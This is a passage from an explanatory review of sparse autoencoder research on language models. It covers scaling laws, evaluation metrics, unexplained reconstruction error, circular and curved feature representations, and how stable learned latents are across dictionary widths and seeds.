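
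### A dictionary for GPT-4

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues published their dictionary for GPT-4, which has 16 million latents. They trained it on 40 billion tokens of activations from five sixths of the way through the model. They used passages of only 64 tokens, which they acknowledged might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

Their main interest was in how quality changes with size. They trained autoencoders with different numbers of latents, $n$, and active latents, $k$, and fitted a formula for the squared error, scaled so that always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1. For $k = 128$ the formula comes to about

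$$L(n) \approx 2.14\, n^{-0.22} + 0.18$$

This gives an error of 0.28 for a million latents and 0.23 for 16 million. The constant 0.18 is the part of the error that extra latents don't reduce. Including it made the fit much better over the sizes they tested. One possible reason they give for this remaining error is that part of the activation is unstructured noise, which is very hard for a dictionary to capture.

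Because a low error doesn't make a dictionary useful, they also measured quality in four other ways.

- They looked for known features, such as the language or sentiment of a text. For each of 61 classification tasks, they checked how well the best single latent could do the task.
- They looked for simple labels, in the form of short word patterns with wildcards, and measured their precision and recall.
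- They ablated latents in GPT-2 small and measured how concentrated the effects were. Ablating a latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14 per cent of the possible output tokens, compared with 60 per cent for a single coordinate of the residual stream.
- They put the reconstruction back into the language model and measured how much worse its predictions became.

Dictionaries with more latents generally did better on all four measures. Allowing more latents to be active at once improved results on the first and third, up to a point, but made the word patterns fit less well.

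The fourth measure can look very good or rather bad depending on the comparison. Researchers often compare the reconstruction with replacing the activation with zeros, and report how much of the increase in loss the reconstruction avoids. If a model's loss is normally 2, but 12 with zeros and 2.2 with the reconstruction, the reconstruction avoids 98 per cent of the increase. The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2 per cent in this way, but zeros raise the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction would score well. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss. For GPT-4 running on the reconstruction, this was 10 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-4. They also said that many of the latents' randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single theme.

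### Open dictionaries since 2024

Outsiders couldn't repeat these experiments on Claude or GPT-4, because neither model's weights are public. Google released Gemma Scope, a set of ready-made sparse autoencoders, for its open model Gemma 2. People can explore them in a browser without writing code, according to Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended this to Gemma 3, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The new set covers every layer and includes transcoders and models that span several layers. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that each autoencoder for a base model also has a version adapted to the chat model. It also says that the team no longer prioritizes fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

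Other groups have kept producing dictionaries of latents. By October 2026, Neuronpedia, an open website for browsing and steering latents, listed dictionaries for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and its search covered 50 million latents and other vectors.

With so many latents, even one conversation gives researchers too much to read. A reply of 300 tokens with 50 latents active on each token produces 15,000 activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. In research notes from June 2026, Anthropic described a turn-averaged SAE, which averages the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and learns to reconstruct that average. The same reply would then produce only 50 activations.

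The researchers trained a turn-averaged sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with an ordinary one. In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answered 95. The strongest ordinary latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the turn-averaged latents the better description of the whole turn 77 per cent of the time. But when asked to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time with the turn-averaged latents and 95 per cent with the ordinary ones, which often reflect specific words from the turn. In their notes, the researchers ask readers to treat such results as preliminary.

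Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked for the parts of a model involved in telling stories. They used existing dictionaries for the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored texts from 1 to 5 for how much each read like a narrative, and selected the latents, neurons and attention heads whose activity rose with the score. They then ablated each set on new texts. The table gives the correlation between a text's narrative score and the increase in loss caused by the ablation.

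| Model | Heads | Neurons | Latents | Random latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

Some of this is expected, because removing latents that are mainly active on stories will probably do the most harm on stories. The changes in the models' writing are more informative. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama wrote a repair guide instead if its latents for characters and their experiences were removed. On the five-point scale for how prominent characters were, the scores of Gemma's stories fell by 1.86 after the researchers ablated all the selected latents, by 0.67 after they ablated the selected neurons, and by 0.36 after they ablated random latents. Liu and colleagues caution that their selection method may favour some kinds of component, so these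 results don't prove that the residual stream matters more than neurons.

Their evidence is also about sets of up to 2,529 latents rather than single latents, and many of the individual labels were poor. One Gemma latent was automatically labelled "punctuation and sentence endings", although it had a correlation of 0.86 with narrative.

### Similar scores from random weights

Much of the evidence that latents are interpretable beyond chosen examples comes from automated scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of the same models with random weights.

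In one version of the model, the researchers replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the input had no consistent meaning. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing and detection.

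In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained one, while the control scored near chance. The autoencoders' reconstructions were often similarly accurate. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, in which trained and random one-layer models scored differently.

It is easy to see how a random model could score well. It still gives the word "dog" much the same vector each time, so a latent can respond to that word, and the label "the word 'dog'" will predict its activations almost perfectly. Heap and colleagues offer two more general explanations. The first is that language is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from most texts, and random layers preserve this. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of strengths and the columns of $D$ are directions,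 then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The strengths are the same as before and only the directions have changed, so a dictionary can still find them.

The other explanation is that random networks create sparse structure themselves. When the researchers passed word vectors through an untrained MLP, the outputs were easier to reconstruct sparsely than the inputs. Even when the input was noise, the outputs were almost as sparse as those from input with sparse structure. The researchers found some support for both explanations and did not determine which matters more.

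Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract, whereas in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens throughout. Heap and colleagues recommend using such measures and routinely comparing results with those from a random model.

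The result weakens any argument that infers learned features from high automated scores, including part of the comparison between latents and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. It weakens the evidence from ablation and steering much less, because a model with random weights makes no sensible predictions for a latent to change. But Templeton and colleagues steered with latents they had chosen, so those experiments provide little evidence about the millions of others in the dictionary.

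## What do the dictionaries leave out?

A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds an activation completely. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 per cent was unexplained. The unexplained part might be noise, or features too rare for a dictionary of that size. It might also be something the model represents in a form that a list of separate directions describes badly.

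### Two flattering scores

Variance explained compares the squared reconstruction error with the squared error from always guessing the average activation. Like the training loss, it doesn't depend on which parts of the activation the model uses. In an invented example, a residual stream has 1,280 coordinates, and 20 of them have 20 times the standard deviation of the rest. If an ordinary coordinate has a variance of 1, the 20 outliers have a total variance of 8,000 and the other coordinates only 1,260. An autoencoder that rebuilt the outliers perfectly and nothing else would explain 86 per cent of the variance. Trained models do have a few unusually large coordinates.

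Researchers therefore also run the model on the reconstruction and calculate the loss recovered, the share of a baseline's increase in loss that the reconstruction avoids:

$$\frac{L_{baseline} - L_{SAE}}{L_{baseline} - L_{model}}$$

$L_{model}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{SAE}$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{baseline}$ is its loss when something uninformative, often a vector of zeros, replaces the activation.

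The score depends heavily on the baseline. For example, Cunningham and colleagues' reconstruction for Pythia-70M raised the perplexity from 25 to 40, so the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rose from 3.22 to 3.69. The table shows how this result would score against three invented baselines. The first is the loss from giving 50,000 tokens equal probability.

| Baseline loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
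| 10.8 | 94% |
| 7 | 88% |
| 5 | 74% |

The GPT-4 dictionary's score of 98.2 per cent was high largely because it was measured against a baseline of zeros. A dictionary may also score well without being properly trained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines are competitive with a fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder on four evaluation metrics.

### Predicting the error

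Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself. "Dark matter" is their name for the part of the activations that autoencoders leave unexplained. Using open dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the original activation:

$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

They fitted $B$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. $B$ accounted for between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary, and they give about half as the overall figure. The prediction would have failed if the error were pure noise. The size of the error was even easier to predict, with a linear function of the activation accounting for 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length.

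A missing feature would produce an error that is linear in the activation $x$. If the dictionary has no latent for a feature with direction $d$, and $d$ is at right angles to everything else, the error contains $(d \cdot x)\,d$. Shrinkage would also produce a linear error, because if every reconstruction is 10 per cent too short, the error is $0.1x$. The Gemma dictionaries' reconstructions were about 10 per cent too short. But the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, and shrinkage alone would make it close to 1.

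Wider dictionaries had less linearly predictable error, as one would expect if this part consists of features that smaller dictionaries leave out. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the remaining error, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed at roughly the same share of the activations' variance as the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude at the same L0. If this continues at larger widths, no dictionary will be wide enough to remove it, though in some other layers the nonlinear error did seem to fall a little with width. The extrapolation fits the formula that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, in which part of the error doesn't depend on the number of latents.

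It is less clear what the nonlinear error consists of. The group trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are in the direction the group expected, but they are small for two parts that are supposed to be different kinds of error.

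The one-step encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause of the error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark replaced it with gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit, which cut the unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They had somewhat more success with dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs that feed into the same point in the stream. The reconstructions from these dictionaries and from the previous layer each predicted between 4 and 14 per cent of the nonlinear error, so at least some of it has structure that another dictionary had already captured.

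### Does the model use the missing part?

The same group ran Gemma 2 9B on the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Adding either part brought the loss back towards normal, roughly in proportion to that part's size. So leaving out the nonlinear error makes the model's predictions worse.

That could simply be because almost any change to an activation disrupts the later layers, even one that removes nothing they use. In 2024 Wes Gurnee compared autoencoder errors with random changes of the same length and found that the errors raised the loss more, which suggested that they removed something especially important. But as Engels and colleagues recount, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Daniel Lee then used random changes that pointed along the difference between two real activations, and the errors no longer looked unusually harmful. A completely random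 direction probably has little to do with anything the model represents, but the difference between two activations does. On this evidence, the missing part matters about as much as a typical change of that size. It still can't be ignored, and researchers who build circuits from latents have to include large error terms that nobody has interpreted.

### Days of the week

Some concepts may be hard for a dictionary to capture because the model doesn't represent them with single directions. The best-known example is the circle on which language models arrange the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) first had to define when a two-dimensional representation is one feature and when it is two.

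Latitude and longitude take two dimensions, but they could be two separate features. Breeds of dog could take many dimensions, with one direction per breed and only one breed present at a time. Under their definition, a feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. A circle can't be split either way. If the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one has to be 0, so they aren't independent, and both are nonzero at most points on the circle, however the axes are turned. Real data rarely fit the definition exactly, so the group measured how close a representation came.

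They used sparse autoencoders to look for such features. An autoencoder could cover the plane of a circle with very few latents, but it would then need several of them to describe most points. The sparsity penalty therefore pushes it to learn many latents that point to different places around the circle. The group sorted latents into clusters with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and examined their shape. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order, and in Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months. Of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the group's combined measure of irreducibility. They found few other clusters they could interpret and weren't sure why. There may be few such features, or the method may miss them.

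The group then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

For the two larger models, they trained a linear probe on the activation at the day's name to read off the position

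$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of the day. They then changed this position to that of another day and set everything else in the activation to its average. If they changed Monday to Thursday in the prompt above, for example, the answer should become "Saturday". In early layers the change worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. The plane they had found by clustering latents worked nearly as well as the probe's own plane. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the pattern of answers suggested that Mistral encodes the day in the angle.

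This is good evidence that the plane carries the starting day, but it doesn't show that the model adds two days by rotating the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues in which a model represents a cyclic concept on a circle but doesn't use the circle for the computation.

Gupta and colleagues also asked whether the circle of days of the week represents times between the days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees for explicit clock times, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of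 about the same size.

They then gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the day's activation halfway to the next day's. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long step in a different direction, which separates early from late times, changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the context shifted the activations for all seven days together. After they subtracted this common shift, the activations fell into seven clusters. They concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They add that days are already discrete, so the result may differ for continuous quantities such as colour.

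If they are right, a dictionary with one latent per day would describe every position that occurs. A quantity with many more values would be harder to describe this way.

### A curve for counting characters

Many texts, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, a language model has to work out whether the next word fits, even though it receives tokens and can't see the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, the next word is "aluminum", which would exceed the 50-character limit, so the model should start a new line.

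The model has to track the number of characters in the current line. When the researchers averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, the 150 averages lay on a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variance. Such a curve is often called a manifold. It can bend through many dimensions, but a single number is enough to locate a point on it. A linear probe still predicted the count almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a probe's success does not show that a quantity is stored as length along one direction.

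The dictionary had 10 million latents and came from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. Ten of its latents covered the curve. Each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges got wider as the counts got higher. For most counts, two latents were active. Together, the ten latents closely approximated all 150 points, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

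There is a reason for the model to bend the curve. An attention head compares two vectors by taking a dot product. If the count $i$ and the line width $k$ were lengths along single directions, the head could only compute something proportional to $ik$, which keeps growing along the line and doesn't change character near its end. If both were points on a circle, the dot product would be

$$\cos(\theta_i - \theta_k)$$

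which is largest when the count equals the width. By rotating one of the two circles, the head could move this peak a few characters earlier and so detect that the end of the line is approaching. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. Several of them use different offsets, and their combined output gives a fairly precise estimate of how many characters are left.

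The researchers tested this account with two interventions. When they replaced the count within the six dimensions, the model's decision about the new line changed accordingly. When they removed the six dimensions, only predictions of new lines got much worse.

### What each design assumes

An autoencoder can find a structure only if its encoder can detect it. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) matches each type of autoencoder to the arrangement of concepts it suits. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the others, while TopK autoencoders suit concepts that point at different angles and all need the same number of dimensions.

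A ReLU latent is active wherever $w \cdot x + c > 0$, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If a model represented "small", "medium" and "large" at distances 1, 2 and 3 along one direction, a latent could respond to "small" alone or "large" alone, but not to "medium" alone, because any flat boundary with "medium" on its active side also has "small" or "large" there. TopK would do no better. Ignoring offsets, doubling an activation's length doubles every latent's input, so the same latents rank highest at all three distances. TopK also uses a fixed number of latents, which is a poor fit if one concept needs a single dimension and another needs six.

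All of these designs also treat tokens as unrelated examples, because the loss scores each activation separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and Sai Sumedh R., 2025) argues that this amounts to assuming that the concepts at one position are independent of those at other positions and follow the same statistics throughout a text. Real activations violate this assumption. For instance, a model uses more dimensions as the text goes on, and the correlations between concepts depend on the context.

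Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides the activation at token $t$ into two parts:

$$x_t = x_t^{\text{predictable}} + x_t^{\text{new}}$$

The first part is what the context already implies, and the second is what the current token adds. Halfway through a French rental contract, the first part should contain the language and document type, and the second should contain most of the latest word's meaning. An ordinary autoencoder processes each token separately, so it has to detect "French" and "contract" again each time.

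### The strong feature hypothesis

Better designs might fix these problems one at a time. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, raised a more basic objection. Lewis Smith was working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He accepted the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis but questioned the strong form, that all or nearly all features are directions. He also questioned the assumption that people can understand each direction in isolation.

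If both were true, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe a model completely, and one could check the model for danger by going through the catalogue. Smith doubted that many researchers would defend this view, but he thought their methods depended on it, for example when they ranked latents by how well a label predicts their activations.

One of his objections is that a larger dictionary may be a worse explanation. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three directions for colours and three for shapes. A wide dictionary may instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". It then describes each example with one active latent instead of two, but it no longer represents colour and shape separately.

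A direction may also have a definite function without representing anything in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions. If a model had such a counter, a researcher would learn very little from reading the passages on which it is active without first understanding the procedure.

Smith's most far-reaching objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can know something without containing a statement of it. When the chess program AlphaZero prefers one move to another after searching 200 moves deep, the preference results from the whole search, and the program may not state its reasons anywhere. Dennett calls such knowledge tacit. Smith argues that some knowledge must be tacit, because an explicit rule is useless without something that applies it, and if that were always another explicit rule, the chain would never end. On this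 view, circuits may be more fundamental than features, which are sometimes just a by-product of them.

The argument shows that a catalogue could be incomplete, but not how much is missing from the catalogue for an actual language model. AlphaZero's search is also a separate program around its neural network, and Smith says he would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. A reader of the essay pointed out that existing techniques can't distinguish between the strong hypothesis being false and it being true with many directions that mean nothing to humans. Smith answered that a structure that clearly has a function in the model but doesn't fit the hypothesis would be evidence against it, and gave the circles for days and months as an example. A defender could reply by letting a feature have several dimensions, but that would make the hypothesis vaguer.

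Reviewing the essay later, he wrote that he should have said outright that the hypothesis is wrong, and that researchers had largely stopped believing it. He still considered sparse autoencoders a useful approximation for exploring a model.

### Covering a curve with directions

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well even when they lie on a curve. If they lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin and the dictionary has ten latents spaced 36 degrees apart, every point is within 18 degrees of a latent. When only the nearest latent is active, the error is the sine of the angle between it and the point, and the reconstruction explains 97 per cent of the variance on average. The reconstruction can be exact if the two nearest latents are active.

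Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this tiling. In the alternative, a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole space that contains the curve, and their strengths vary smoothly as a point moves along it. On artificial data built from known shapes, the team's autoencoders came closest to this alternative when about four latents were active at a time. When more were active, several redundant latents responded to each point. In language models, the team found a mixture of the two, with some stretches of a curve divided more finely than necessary and others covered several times over.

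A tiled curve is all there in the reconstruction, but a person who reads the latents one by one won't see it. Each of the ten latents gets its own label, and nothing in the list says that the tenth is next to the first. Steering also goes wrong. Suppose a point lies at 0 degrees on the circle and a researcher wants to move it to the next latent, at 36 degrees, by adding that latent's direction at strength 1:

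$$(1, 0) + (0.81, 0.59) = (1.81, 0.59)$$

The new point is at 18 degrees, half as far round as intended, and 1.9 units from the centre, almost twice the radius of the circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason steering with single latents often works poorly. This explanation is plausible, though other faults in a dictionary could have the same effect.

Computations also become harder to follow. If line width also took ten latents, describing how an attention head compares line width with the character count would involve up to 100 separate interactions, while a geometric description needs only one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax".

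Researchers can recover some of the lost structure afterwards. Clustering latents with similar directions revealed the circles in GPT-2. Bhalla and colleagues argue that similar directions aren't always enough. They instead group latents by whether they tend to be active together, as neighbouring tiles are, or to exclude each other, as distant tiles do. This method found both known and new curves, but they consider it unreliable when one latent belongs to several structures. The Haiku researchers also started from individual latents. They suspected a curve because several counting latents were often active at once, and they could plot it because they knew which number to plot it against. They expect this to be much harder for concepts that nobody knows how to put on a scale.

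## Is there one correct set of features?

Two dictionaries can cover the same curve with different latents and reconstruct it equally well. Labelling the latents in both would then produce two descriptions of one model. That is no great problem if latents are just a convenient summary, but many researchers hoped for a list of the parts that the model itself computes with.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique (no alternative is equally good), complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Researchers first hoped that neurons and attention heads would meet these conditions. Bricken and colleagues later conjectured that a large enough sparse autoencoder might find the true features.

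The latents also have to be reliable. If a latent labelled "US cities" does not activate on "Detroit", the list of latents is misleading even if it is unique, complete and atomic.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

Bricken and colleagues noticed that latents change with the width of the dictionary. One of their dictionaries had a single latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A wider dictionary had three: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called feature splitting, and it represents the same information in finer detail. Wider dictionaries can also represent things that narrower ones don't. Templeton and colleagues found latents for particular chemical elements that their smaller dictionary lacked.

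Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to separate the two cases. They used eight autoencoders for the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope. Because a reconstruction is a sum, it can mix latents from two dictionaries:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in A} f_i d_i + \sum_{j \in B} g_j e_j$$

Here $A$ is the set of latents kept from the smaller dictionary, with strengths $f_i$ and directions $d_i$. $B$ is the set taken from the larger one, with strengths $g_j$ and directions $e_j$, and $b$ is a weighted average of the two learned centres. Suppose a researcher adds one latent from the larger dictionary without removing any. If the error falls, the latent contains information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had this information, and the sum now counts it twice.

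Testing every combination would take far too long, so the group instead found, for each latent in the larger dictionary, the most similar direction in the smaller one. For GPT-2, they called a latent novel if the cosine similarity was below 0.7, because adding such latents usually reduced the error. They called the rest reconstruction latents, which have to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary, often several at once.

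Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smallest dictionary had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with it. The smallest dictionary had an average squared error of 3.29 on tokens where this latent was active and 2.70 on other tokens. The larger dictionary's errors were 2.52 and 2.23, so its error rose about half as much on the tokens where the latent was active.

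The researchers moved in steps from the dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents, and the error fell on average as they did so. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete. The experiment can't show whether some larger dictionary would be complete, but even Templeton and colleagues' largest one, with 34 million latents, had no latents for many London boroughs.

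### Taking Einstein apart

Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in a smaller one. These latents seem closer to the compounds Smith had warned about, such as a single latent for "blue square". Splitting can't explain them, because it turns one general latent into several specific ones.

To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 directions that a first one had learned from GPT-2, using each direction as one training example. The meta-SAE learned 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

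A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposed into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words beginning with R. To test whether such decompositions make sense in general, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It picked correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

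The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. A wider dictionary is therefore more complete, but its latents are more often compounds of those in a narrower one. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives a set that is both complete and atomic.

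The evidence against atomicity is incomplete, however. The meta-SAE left 45 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions unexplained. Decomposing a direction into readable parts also doesn't show that GPT-2 uses those parts separately, since the model might use "Einstein" as a whole.

### The same data with a different seed

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If there is one correct dictionary and training finds it, changing the seed shouldn't change the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using an MLP in Pythia-160M. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, from different seeds on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

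Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's reading vectors and once on the decoder's directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared.

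Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of latents unique to one dictionary. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an average dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were hard to interpret, but some had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on detection. The latent matched to it in a second autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder might never have learned that the model distinguishes such citations.

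Overlap fell when the dictionaries had more latents or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, both standard and gated, overlapped more than TopK ones. These differences may explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries, reported that over 90 per cent of latents were shared.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on the residual stream. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the test was easier because it compared only the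 decoders and the dictionaries were half the size.

They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The table gives their results for several designs, all with 16,384 latents.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
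| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The ReLU autoencoders were the most stable and had the worst reconstruction at a given L0. Poor reconstruction doesn't fully account for their stability, because the autoencoders in the second ReLU row and the first TopK row explain about the same share of the variance. But the ReLU autoencoders in that comparison needed nearly three times as many active latents.

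There were many unstable latents, but they mattered less than the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable latents, and sets of unstable latents four times as large because unstable latents were active less often. Removing the unstable sets harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Unstable latents mostly responded to surface details, such as fragments of words. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88 per cent accuracy from their labels alone.

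They also found that the unstable latents of different runs span much the same part of the activation space, though their individual directions differ. As a two-dimensional example, suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle, and one autoencoder covers it with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another could do just as well with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every latent in the second is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the first, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match, but both sets span the same plane.

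Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which they confined to one plane. Latents for the other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding into a small subspace is enough to cause instability, though the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove every unstable latent in GPT-2 has this cause. About 8 per cent of latents were still unstable even after 10 billion tokens of training.

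The seed test distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than automated label scores do. Those scores can be nearly as high for a random network as for a trained one, but the share of stable latents collapsed when the researchers gave GPT-2 random weights. So at least some of the overlap between dictionaries reflects what the model has learned.

Two latents with matching directions may still affect the model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing whether edits made with each latent change the model's output in the same way. In the vision model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passed this test at layer 11 than at layer 6.

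### "Short" doesn't begin with S

A latent may have a plausible label and reappear in every run, yet fail to activate on examples that obviously fit the label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for such failures using a task with indisputable answers, naming the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan" beginning with T, followed by a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream at that word and compared each probe with the most similar latent from Gemma Scope.

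None of the Gemma Scope autoencoders tested did as well as the probes. Latent 6510 in one layer 3 dictionary seemed to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", although the probe correctly classified the word's first letter and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead, and its direction includes a small component along the probe's direction for S.

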